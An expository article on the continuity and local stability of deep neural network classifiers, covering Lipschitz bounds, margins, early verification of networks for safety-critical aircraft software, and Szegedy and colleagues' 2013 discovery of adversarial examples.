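# Are deep neural networks continuous, and does their local instability rule out safety-critical use?

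## What it means for a network to be continuous, smooth or stable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, and a training procedure sets them using examples. Many networks are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. Deep networks, which have many layers of computation, became the dominant method for this task after one of them, AlexNet, easily won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. In 2013 researchers found that changes too small to see could make such classifiers mislabel an image, and they described the learned mappings as "fairly discontinuous". A widely read commentary of May 2014 concluded that nobody could rely on a neural network in a safety-critical system until the problem was solved.

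The numbers that an ordinary network computes vary continuously with its input, so the claim of discontinuity is literally true only of the label it returns. Every classifier that uses more than one label is discontinuous in this sense, even a flawless one, so discontinuity alone is not a fault. Any fault lies in how small a change to the input is enough to change the label.

### The scores are continuous

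A digital image reaches a network as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three per pixel for colour). Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, write the network as a chain of layers,

$$F = \Phi_\ell \circ \dots \circ \Phi_1, \qquad \Phi_i(z) = \sigma(A_i z + b_i).$$

Each layer multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix of weights $A_i$, adds a vector $b_i$, and applies a simple function $\sigma$, the activation, to every component of the result. A common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer outputs $c$ real numbers, one for each class. The map $F$ from the network's input to these numbers is the score function.

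A function is continuous at an input if, for any positive tolerance, however small, the output changes by less than that tolerance everywhere within some positive distance of the input. Multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector is continuous, and so is ReLU. A composition of continuous maps is continuous, so $F$ is continuous whatever values training gave to the weights, and no experiment could show otherwise.

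Continuity holds for standard networks but not for every kind. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) name two kinds that are discontinuous by design: quantized networks, which round their internal values to a few levels, and spiking networks, whose units emit all-or-nothing pulses.

In calculus, a smooth function has derivatives everywhere. A ReLU network is not smooth in this sense, because ReLU has a kink at zero. In the literature on robustness, "smooth" usually means instead that the output changes slowly as the input changes.

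### The label is not continuous, and could not be

To get from scores to an answer, the classifier picks the class with the highest score:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_i F_i(x).$$

This $f$ is the decision function. The formula defines a single label only where one score is higher than all the others. *Persistent Classification* (2024) therefore treats argmax as returning a set of classes, which has more than one member when classes tie for the highest score. Software must break ties by some rule, such as taking the first class on the list, but the choice of rule does not affect what follows.

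Suppose that $f$ gives inputs $a$ and $b$ different labels. On the straight line from $a$ to $b$, let $p$ be the furthest point before which every input has $a$'s label. If $p$ also has that label, inputs with other labels lie arbitrarily close beyond it. If $p$ has a different label, inputs with $a$'s label lie arbitrarily close before it. In both cases, some inputs arbitrarily close to $p$ have a different label from $p$, so $f$ is discontinuous there. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, prove the same result using open sets. They show that a classifier on a box of possible inputs, or any other connected space, is continuous if and only if it is constant.

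The proof uses no facts about neural networks or training, and it doesn't assume that the classifier makes mistakes. If a photograph of a panda gradually morphs into a photograph of a wombat, even a perfect classifier that must label every image "panda" or "wombat" has to switch labels somewhere along the way. The switch is harmless among images that show neither animal, but quite harmful next to a clear picture of a panda.

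A classifier can avoid the jump by returning "panda or wombat" near the switch, though the answer is then indefinite. Zhou and colleagues show that any approximation of a non-constant classifier must return more than one label for at least one input if the approximation is robust in their technical sense.

Every function on stored images of a fixed size is continuous, even one that assigns labels at random, because there are only finitely many such images. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels at 8 bits per pixel, for example, is one of $256^{784}$ possibilities, or roughly $10^{1888}$. If brightness is scaled to run from 0 to 1, two different images differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel. No other image lies within a smaller distance of a given image, so the condition for continuity holds trivially.

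The label still jumps, though. One image file can be turned into another by changing one pixel by one grey level at a time. If the two files have different labels, the label must change at some step. Every classifier with more than one label, including the infallible sorter, therefore gives different labels to some pair of images that differ by a single grey level in a single pixel. The same program counts as discontinuous on the continuum of possible inputs but continuous on the files it will actually receive. It is therefore more useful to ask how far the inputs that matter are from the nearest place where the label changes than to ask whether the program is continuous.

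Badger (2023), in *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance*, accepts that ordinary networks are strictly continuous but argues that training pushes them towards discontinuous functions, since no continuous map between spaces of different dimension can be both one-to-one and onto. The theorem is correct but does not apply here, because the trained networks are one-to-one only over a finite dataset, and a continuous function can send finitely many different inputs to any outputs. The "approximate discontinuity" that Badger describes is ordinarily called a steep slope.

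### Distances, slopes and margins

A perturbation is a change $\delta$ added to an input $x$, and a norm measures its size. Two norms do most of the work:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The Euclidean norm is ordinary distance, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any one pixel. They can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Raising every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by one grey level gives a maximum norm of 1/255, about 0.004, and a Euclidean norm of 28/255, about 0.11. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 in both. A claim that a network tolerates perturbations of size 0.1 is therefore meaningless without a stated norm. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the choice of norm does not affect whether a function is continuous, but which measure best suits real perturbations remains an open problem.

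The Lipschitz constant of the score function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

$$L = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\|F(x) - F(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}.$$

A network's global Lipschitz constant is the smallest upper bound on the ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. A local constant covers only pairs within a stated distance of a given input, so it cannot exceed the global one and may be much smaller. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give a bound on the global constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers. They warn that this bound may be pessimistic because the slopes near a particular input can be much gentler.

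Any function with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, but some continuous functions don't have one. For example, $x^2$ is continuous on the whole number line but gets steeper without limit. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), every feed-forward network of standard layers has a finite constant, except those with attention layers, which are the core of today's language models and multiply parts of the input by one another. A non-constant decision function has no finite constant. If different labels are treated as a distance of 1 apart, the ratio of label distance to input distance grows without bound, because inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close. When specialists speak of a "Lipschitz classifier", they mean one whose score function is Lipschitz.

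The margin at an input is the highest score minus the second highest:

$$m(x) = F_{f(x)}(x) - \max_{j \neq f(x)} F_j(x).$$

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score, so the margin there is zero. Some writers, including von Berg and colleagues, instead use "margin" for the distance in input space from $x$ to the nearest input with a different label. That is better called the distance to the decision boundary, since a classifier can have a large margin and a small distance, or the reverse.

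Local stability at $x$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ means that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Every classifier is stable at every input within distance zero, so the property says something only once $\varepsilon$ has a value.

An adversarial example is a failure of local stability that results in a misclassification. Petersen and Zech set three conditions: the altered input lies within a stated distance of the original; a human would put both in the same class, and that class makes sense for the task; and the classifier is right about the original and wrong about the altered input. The term refers to inputs that someone found by searching for errors. Such a search ends in a blind spot, which is a region of misclassified inputs that lies very close to a correctly classified input and exists whether or not anyone searches for it.

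### Steepness matters only relative to the margin

It is natural to expect that a steep score function makes for an unstable classifier. Taken alone, steepness says almost nothing. Let the input be a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, let there be two classes A and B, and let

$$F(x) = k(x - 0.5)$$

be the score of B minus the score of A. The label is B when $F(x)$ is positive and A otherwise, and the margin is the absolute value of $F(x)$.

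The Lipschitz constant of $F$ is 1 when $k = 1$ and 1000 when $k = 1000$, but the two classifiers give the same label to every input. At $x = 0.6$, the decision boundary is 0.1 away for both, while the margin is 0.1 for the first and 100 for the second. A perturbation of 0.05 towards the boundary halves both margins. Von Berg and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz constant of the score function need not reflect where the boundary is, because one can rescale the scores without changing any prediction.

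(The decisions are identical; the stated confidence need not be. Classifiers often convert scores into probabilities by a formula called softmax. At $x = 0.51$ it gives B a probability of 0.5025 when $k = 1$ and 0.99995 when $k = 1000$. So steepness does matter to a designer whose system acts on the confidence as well as on the label.)

Like the straight line, the function $F(x) = \sin(1000x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1000 over the whole number line. It also has derivatives of every order, so it is smooth in the calculus sense. But its margin never exceeds 1. The label flips 318 times between 0 and 1, and no input is more than 0.0016 from a flip, which is less than half a grey level on the 8-bit scale. This instability is roughly what people fear when they call a network discontinuous, but here it occurs in a continuous function.

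The sine and the steep straight line have the same maximum slope but different margins. For both straight lines, dividing the margin at 0.6 by the slope gives 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Petersen and Zech reach the same ratio by considering how an attacker could change the label. A ReLU network is exactly linear within some distance of most inputs, and within that distance a perturbation of roughly the margin divided by the local slope can flip the label. Small margins and steep slopes both make adversarial examples possible. If a bound on the slope is known, dividing the margin by that bound gives a certificate, a distance within which the label provably cannot change.

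### Stable is not the same as correct

A classifier that returns "panda" for every input is stable under perturbations of any size, and its scores can have a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it is useless. A milder form of this problem matters in practice because, as Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is right. If the classifier gives the wrong class a large margin at $x$, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label throughout a neighbourhood of $x$. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at the moment of use, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

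The opposite failure, which made the subject famous, can occur in just two dimensions. Let each input be a pair $(x_1, x_2)$, let the true class depend only on the sign of $x_1$, and let $x_2 = 0$ for every input in the data. A classifier that uses the sign of $0.01x_1 + x_2$ is right on all of the data and would score 100% on a test set drawn from the same source. But at $(1, 0)$ its margin is only 0.01, so lowering $x_2$ by 0.011 flips the predicted label without changing the true class. The slope here is about 1, as gentle as in the first straight line. Petersen and Zech construct a similar case to show that a classifier can be correct wherever data occur and still have an adversarial example next to every data point.

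Neither accuracy nor stability implies the other, so researchers usually report them jointly. Robust accuracy at distance $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and at which it is stable within $\varepsilon$. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that always returns the same label scores 10% at every distance. Certified robust accuracy counts only correctly labeled inputs at which stability has been proved, so it is a lower bound on the true share. Empirical robust accuracy counts correctly labeled inputs on which the known attacks have failed. It is an upper bound because a better attack may succeed on some of them.

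### Safety-critical systems

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, such as the flight controls of an airliner or the brakes of a train. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect each catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a continuously operating safety function to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at the lowest integrity level and fewer than one per 100 million hours at the highest.

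Brau and colleagues write that a deployed system of this kind is "only as reliable as the measurement of its robustness". This conflates robustness, which they define as a distance around an input, with reliability, which is a frequency of failure over time. Inferring reliability from robustness also requires the operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs in use. The profile matters because a stable but wrong answer can greatly raise the failure rate if the input is common, while a blind spot adds nothing to the rate if no input ever enters it.

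## Before 2013: neural networks in safety-related systems

Engineers distrusted neural networks in safety-critical systems long before adversarial examples were discovered. They complained that a network has no specification a person can read, that nobody can trace a safety requirement to the part of the network that meets it, and that nobody can predict how it will behave away from the training data. None of these complaints is about tiny changes to the input. According to the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), developers mostly kept networks out of systems with safety or security requirements because they had no effective way to guarantee correct behaviour. The first attempts at rigorous verification came in the early 2000s, mostly for aircraft applications.

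### What safety engineers objected to

An engineer can trace each requirement of ordinary software to the lines of code that implement it, but a trained network contains only a list of weights. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, complained that typical networks spread their function across these weights in a way nobody can understand. This is a problem for anyone writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British Defence Standard 00-55 required the argument to come from analysis as well as testing. With a network, developers could only test, and they usually reported one overall error for a set of examples, which doesn't show which inputs the network gets wrong or whether those failures are dangerous.

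Kurd and Kelly concluded that neural networks in critical settings typically only advised. They cited Lisboa's 2001 review for the UK Health and Safety Executive for the range of uses, which included medicine, industrial control and defence.

Kurd and Kelly's criteria require a network to represent the desired function, or a known part of it, and to stay predictable and repeatable while it learns. It must also tolerate faults in its inputs, defined as inputs outside the specified set, and never produce a hazardous output. An adversarial example need not be a fault in this sense, since every pixel can have a legal value. They suggest a monitor that keeps outputs within bounds, but it would not catch an adversarial example if the wrong label is a permitted output. Only the requirement that the network represent the correct function covers adversarial examples, and Kurd and Kelly did not think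 testing alone could show that a network meets it.

Some researchers instead tried to make networks readable. Darrah, Taylor and Skias extracted rules from a type of network used in flight control to find out whether the rules could help verify it. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) constrained the network itself so that people could describe its behaviour in meaningful expressions. They had already proposed a network of fuzzy rules for aircraft engines in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005).

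Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, appeared in 1998 and in a second edition in 2010. Its table of techniques for software architecture lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1, the lowest. The entry is narrower than its reputation suggests, since it concerns using AI to correct faults in a system and does not mention neural networks by name. "Not recommended" is also not a ban, but developers who use the technique should justify it and agree the justification with the assessor.

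In the first flight tests of NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, a neural network helped control a modified F-15 fighter. The magazine Tech Briefs reported that the network determined the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which measure how strongly the aircraft responds to changes in its motion and its control surfaces. A conventional algorithm then used these derivatives to set the strength of the control commands. A NASA fact sheet lists developing verification procedures for "non-deterministic" networks as one of the project's aims.

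Learning in flight was the hard part, because if the weights keep changing, the network in the air may no longer be the one tested on the ground. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues wrote that engineers still had to develop rigorous verification methods for adaptive software, and Gupta, Guenther and colleagues wrote that such controllers could be used safely only if they were properly verified. In the meantime, the project relied on limiters to reduce the effect of erroneous network commands, and pilots limited sideways transients to half a g, according to Burken and Larson's *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (2009).

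### The assumption of smooth interpolation

Much of this work seems to rest on a rarely stated assumption that a network interpolates smoothly between its training examples. If it is nearly right at two similar inputs, it should be nearly right at the inputs between them. The danger would then come from inputs far from any example. Kurd and Kelly's suggestion of a "gating network", which receives only data from a validated area of the input space, makes most sense under this assumption. It keeps out unfamiliar inputs but doesn't prevent errors on familiar ones.

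Aircraft software often uses look-up tables, which store the correct output at regularly spaced inputs. To interpolate for an input in between, the software takes a weighted average of the neighbouring stored outputs, so the result always stays within their range.

A neural network need not stay within the same limits, even if it is continuous. For example, $\sin(1000x)$ is continuous, but a tester who evaluated it only at multiples of $\pi/1000$ would see only zeros.

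The assumption was still fair for many networks of the period. With three or four inputs, engineers could cover the input range densely with examples, and the output of a network with a handful of hidden units (units between the input and the output) can't oscillate much. Such a network could still fail through overtraining, where it fits its examples too closely and gives poor outputs elsewhere. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, set out to rule this out by proof.

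### From finitely many tests to a guarantee

Zakrzewski worked on aircraft fuel systems at Goodrich, an aerospace company. In one of his examples, a table takes three numbers that describe the surface of the fuel and returns the quantity of fuel in the tank. Such tables can be very large. A table with 21 values for each of five inputs has about 4 million entries, while a network with five inputs and 30 hidden units has 211 weights. The network can therefore replace the table and use much less memory, provided that its outputs are nearly the same everywhere.

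He thought that networks had a reputation for unpredictability because people confused training with the trained network. Training can be unpredictable, but once the weights are fixed, a feed-forward network is a deterministic function. On this view, nobody has to explain the weights if the output can be checked over the whole range of inputs. Kurd and Kelly therefore went too far two years later, at least for small networks with fixed weights, when they stated that analytical certification methods were completely absent.

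The details are in Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*. He first sets a lower and an upper limit for every input, which makes the set of possible inputs a box. The software clips any value that falls outside. Next he computes a bound on the network's slope from its weights. With one hidden layer, the network is

$$f(x) = w_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{p} w_k\, \gamma(v_k \cdot x + b_k),$$

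where $\gamma$ is the activation function, $v_k$ holds the weights into hidden unit $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight from that unit to the output. If $\gamma$ is never steeper than $s$, moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the output of unit $k$ by at most $s\|v_k\|_2\, d$. Adding up the units gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant:

$$K = s \sum_{k=1}^{p} |w_k|\, \|v_k\|_2.$$

He then lays a regular grid over the box and runs the network at every grid point.

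With a single input, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be neighbouring grid points a distance $h$ apart, with outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. For any $x$ between them, the slope bound gives

$$f(x) \le y_1 + K(x - x_1) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) \le y_2 + K(x_2 - x).$$

The average of the two right-hand sides does not depend on $x$. The same reasoning from below gives a matching lower limit, so that

$$\frac{y_1+y_2}{2} - \frac{Kh}{2} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \frac{y_1+y_2}{2} + \frac{Kh}{2}.$$

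Suppose that $K = 2$, the grid points are 0.1 apart, and the network returns 0.50 and 0.54 at two neighbours. Every output between them must then lie between 0.42 and 0.62. Halving the spacing halves the uncertainty. Applied to $\sin(1000x)$ at multiples of $\pi/1000$, the method gives limits of about ±1.57, so anyone using it would know that the zeros at the grid points do not show that the function is zero between them.

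With $n$ inputs, the grid divides the box into cells with $2^n$ corners each. The average output over the corners, $\bar y$, takes the place of $(y_1+y_2)/2$:

$$\bar y - K D \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \bar y + K D.$$

Here $D$ is the largest average distance a point in the cell can have from the corners. It equals the average distance from one corner to all of them. The lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit across all the cells hold for the entire box.

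Zakrzewski applies the idea to the difference between the network and the table to show that the network is accurate as well as bounded. This difference can change no faster than the sum of their slopes. In the patent he also uses the slopes of both functions at the grid points, which gives much tighter limits when the network follows the table closely.

The same construction could apply to a classifier. The label cannot change within a cell if the lower limit on one class's score minus each other class's score stays above zero throughout the cell.

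Zakrzewski also allowed for worst-case perturbations. In his other example, the network estimates fuel from noisy sensors, and he widened the limits by $K$ times the largest possible size of the noise. The wider limits cover every noise vector within the stated bounds, including any that an attacker might choose. A finer grid cannot remove this extra uncertainty, because it comes from the sensors.

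The guarantee holds only if the true state of the tank lies within the box, the noise stays within its bounds, and the simulation that links the fuel to the sensor readings is accurate. Most importantly, Zakrzewski needs a trusted function to compare the network with. For fuel in a tank, this function can be calculated from the tank's geometry, but no such function exists for deciding whether a photograph shows a panda, which is why people train a network to do it. His method makes it unnecessary to read the weights, but it does not resolve the oldest complaint, that the specification is missing.

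### Why the grid fails for images

A grid with 10 points per axis has 100 points for two inputs and 1,000 for three. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so its grid has $10^{784}$ points. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, testing every combination would take $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, runs of the network.

Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, calculated the computing time, assuming 21 points per axis and 20 million evaluations per second. The times given below for five inputs follow from the same assumptions.

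| Inputs | Test points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | about 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

Faster computers barely move this limit. A machine a million times faster would still need over 400,000 years for 20 inputs.

The guarantee also gets weaker with more inputs, even at the same grid spacing, because the corners of a cell are further apart. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and has 10 grid points, $D$ is about 0.12 for three inputs and 2.2 for 784. With the same slope bound, the 784-input image network would need about 160 points per axis to match the precision of the three-input network.

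Zakrzewski's alternative was to test at random. If a network fails on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of randomly drawn inputs, the chance that $M$ independent draws all pass is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^M$. To push this chance down to $\delta$, a tester needs roughly

$$M \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

draws without a failure. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula. With both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, about 14 million draws are enough, which takes less than a second on the same computer. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to one in a billion raises the time to about 12 minutes.

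Random testing takes far less time than the grid, but it shows only that failures are probably rare, whereas the grid rules them out everywhere in the box. A region of failures occupying a trillionth of the box would have about a 99% chance of going undetected in the 12-minute test, however close it lay to an ordinary input. The failure rate is also measured per random draw, so it applies in operation only if the draws follow the distribution of inputs the system meets in use. In *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (2004), Zakrzewski called the method a viable alternative to the grid, though whether certification authorities would accept statistical evidence was still a matter for discussion.

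Another solution is to divide up the situations that produce the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. Zakrzewski did this for the noisy sensors by placing the grid over the state of the tank. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) extends the idea to camera images in a case where two variables describe the camera's position. The method divides the range of these variables into tiles, bounds both the true answer and the network's output for each tile, and compares the bounds. The number of tiles therefore doesn't depend on the number of pixels. But the guarantee covers only images that the model of the scene can produce, and few scenes can be described by just two variables.

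### A solver in place of the grid

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, replace the network with a coarser, "abstract" version instead of using a uniform grid. A network is safe here if its output always stays within stated bounds, and the abstract version is built so that if it is safe, the real one is too. A program called HySAT searches for an input that makes the abstract network's output unsafe. If it finds none, the real network is proved safe. If it finds one, they test it on the real network, where an unsafe output is a genuine fault. Otherwise the input is a false alarm caused by too coarse an abstraction, so they refine the abstraction and search again. Adding the false alarms to the training data kept the network's outputs closer to the safe range.

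Their test case was a network with three hidden units, trained on 141 examples to predict the position of a robot's hand from the angles of six joints. Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, observed that the network was tiny by later standards and that one could calculate the position exactly without learning. She also found the verified property, that the output stays within certain bounds, rather dull, since a line of code that clips the output would guarantee it. She could not see what the property would mean for a classifier, which outputs a label rather than a quantity.

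By 2011, Pulina and Tacchella had considered a better candidate, "local safety", in a follow-up paper. From a quick look, Kuper took this to mean that an input close to a training example must give an output close to that example's. This is nearly the same as the local stability that became central to later work on adversarial examples. Kuper wondered whether the notion would still be useful for inputs with very many dimensions, where it is much less obvious what "close" should mean.

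## 2013 and 2014: the discovery of blind spots and the claim that networks cannot be relied on

Researchers had already tested nearly the same property on images by the time Kuper raised her doubt about inputs with very many dimensions. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, mostly from Google and New York University, looked for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a picture. They reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they always found one, and that people could hardly see it.

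### The assumption and the search

Deep networks had become popular partly because they generalise far from their training examples. A good one can recognise a car from an angle that no training photograph shows. Researchers who explained this ability took for granted that the network would also be right very close to its training examples. Szegedy and colleagues spelled out the assumption: for a small enough distance $\varepsilon$, the network gives the correct class a high probability at every input within $\varepsilon$ of a training image. They called this a smoothness assumption and noted that it underlies many kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to stored examples.

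Read literally, the assumption is true for networks with continuous scores. If such a network is confidently right about an image, it is also confidently right about every image within some small enough distance $\varepsilon$. The important question was whether $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as a change that people can't see.

For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem

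$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

In words, they wanted the shortest change $r$ that gives the image the label $l$ while every pixel keeps a legal brightness. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a sum instead:

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l).$$

The loss falls as the network gets closer to predicting $l$, and the coefficient $c$ sets how heavily large changes to the image are penalised. They also searched over $c$ to find a small change that still produced the label. The optimiser, L-BFGS, follows the slope of the function downhill, so the search works only because the loss varies continuously with the image. Their abstract nevertheless described the networks' mappings as "fairly discontinuous".

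The search is approximate and may miss a shorter change, so any distance it returns is an upper limit on the true distance to the label $l$.

### How small the changes were

The first tests used MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues measured each change by its root-mean-square size per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and called this the distortion. Multiplying the distortion by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, gives the Euclidean norm of the change. The distortions in the table are averages over changes that reduced the classifier's accuracy on the training images to 0%.

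| Classifier | Error on unaltered test digits | Average distortion | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, very strong weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
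| Autoencoder features with a classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

A distortion of 0.06 is about 15 grey levels out of 255. The altered digits look slightly dirty but are still easy to read. For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large. People could hardly read the result, but the network's accuracy was still 51%.

Noise fails to produce the errors because it is spread over all 784 pixels. Suppose the nearest part of the decision boundary is flat and 1.7 away from the image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel has a total length of about 2.8, which is longer than that distance, but it typically moves the image by only 0.1 in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Crossing the boundary would take a draw 17 standard deviations from the mean. In the experiments, noise of this size caused no errors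 in either of the two-layer networks.

A linear classifier has no hidden layers, and its scores before softmax are perfectly smooth, with the same slope everywhere. But the one with the weak weight penalty failed at a distortion of 0.062, between the values for the two ordinary deep networks. So these results don't show that the instability is peculiar to deep networks, or to curved and jagged functions. Goodfellow, one of the team, later blamed the networks' errors on their being too linear. A stronger weight penalty made the linear classifier harder to fool but nearly tripled its error on ordinary digits.

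On photographs, the changes were much smaller. Szegedy and colleagues picked images at random and altered each one until AlexNet classified it as an ostrich. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels. If the formula and scale are the same as for the digits, this is a Euclidean norm of about 2.5 on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers. They also fooled a car detector built on QuocNet, a network with about a billion coefficients trained on unlabelled YouTube images.

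The researchers also tried using adversarial examples as training data. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on a constantly refreshed mixture of digits and adversarial examples, misclassified under 1.2% of ordinary test digits. The error rate was 1.6% with a weight penalty alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. Adversarial training improved the results only when they also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the hidden layers. These error rates are for ordinary digits, so they don't show whether a new search for adversarial examples would fool the new network just as easily.

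Security researchers had already found the phenomenon while studying opponents who disguise an input, such as a malicious file, so that a detector lets it through. Biggio and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a conference in Prague in September 2013, three months before the paper on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) cites both papers for the finding that small deliberate changes easily fool machine learning. The later paper, by Szegedy and colleagues, showed the scale of the problem in the networks that had just transformed computer vision, and found that errors carry over from one network to another.

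### Errors that carry over to other networks

To test whether each network's errors came from the accidents of its own training, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, then altered the test images to fool each network and tested the altered images on the other two.

Digits altered to fool a network trained on one half of the data caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other half. Gaussian noise of about the same size caused error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, close to the networks' normal rate. The effect is real but modest, since over 90% of the altered digits did not fool a network trained on the other half. Scaling the same changes up to a distortion of 0.1 raised the error rates between halves to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size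 still caused error rates below 3%.

Networks trained on the same data had more errors in common. At the larger distortion, each of the two networks trained on the same half of the data misclassified at least 96% of the other's adversarial examples, even though the networks had different numbers of units.

This matters for safety because attackers without access to the network in the product may be able to develop an attack on a substitute they build themselves. It also means that a designer who runs two networks side by side, hoping that one will catch the other's mistakes, can't assume that they fail independently.

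### What the slopes of AlexNet allow

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how much a small change to the input could grow as it passed through AlexNet. They used each layer's weights to compute an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the bound is the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector.

The five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, have bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. The three remaining layers have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. Multiplying the eight numbers gives a bound for the network as a whole, if we leave out its normalisation layers:

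$$L \le 2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 8 \times 10^5.$$

A change of Euclidean norm 2.5 could therefore move the scores by as much as 2 million, which is enough to change the label to "ostrich". But this is an upper bound, and a real change would reach it only if every layer stretched it as far as possible. Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds guarantee that they don't. They suggested penalising the bounds during training. Later researchers found ways to estimate the slope of a whole network much more tightly.

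The product is useless as a certificate. The difference between two scores can change at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ times as fast as the input, so a margin $m$ guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance of $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. The margin would have to be about 4,400 for the guarantee to cover even an image file that differs by one grey level in one pixel.

### Near almost every input, but not dense

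At the end of the paper, Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network can get nearly all test images right when there is an error very close to each of them. Their "possible explanation" was that errors have extremely low probability, so that test sets rarely or never contain one, but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image.

The rational numbers, or fractions, are dense on the number line because every interval, however short, contains one. They also have a total length of zero, so a number drawn at random from an interval is almost certainly not a fraction. A network with continuous scores cannot have errors distributed like this, though the analogy is attractive because fractions are both rare and close to every point.

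Suppose that the network labels $x$ correctly as class $i$ with a positive margin. For every other class $j$, the difference $F_i - F_j$ is positive at $x$. This difference is continuous, so it stays positive within some distance $r_j$ of $x$. There are only finitely many classes, and we can take $r$ to be the smallest of these distances. Within $r$ of $x$, class $i$ still has the highest score:

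$$f(x') = i \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| < r.$$

If the true class is also the same throughout this ball, the ball contains no errors. If errors were dense, every ball would contain one. So errors can't be dense around any input that the network classifies correctly with a positive margin, and for AlexNet even the crude slope bound gives a positive $r$.

The comparison with fractions also fails on rarity. If the network gives a wrong label with a positive margin, it gives the same label throughout a small ball around that input. A blind spot therefore has positive volume, unlike the set of fractions, so someone drawing inputs at random would eventually hit it.

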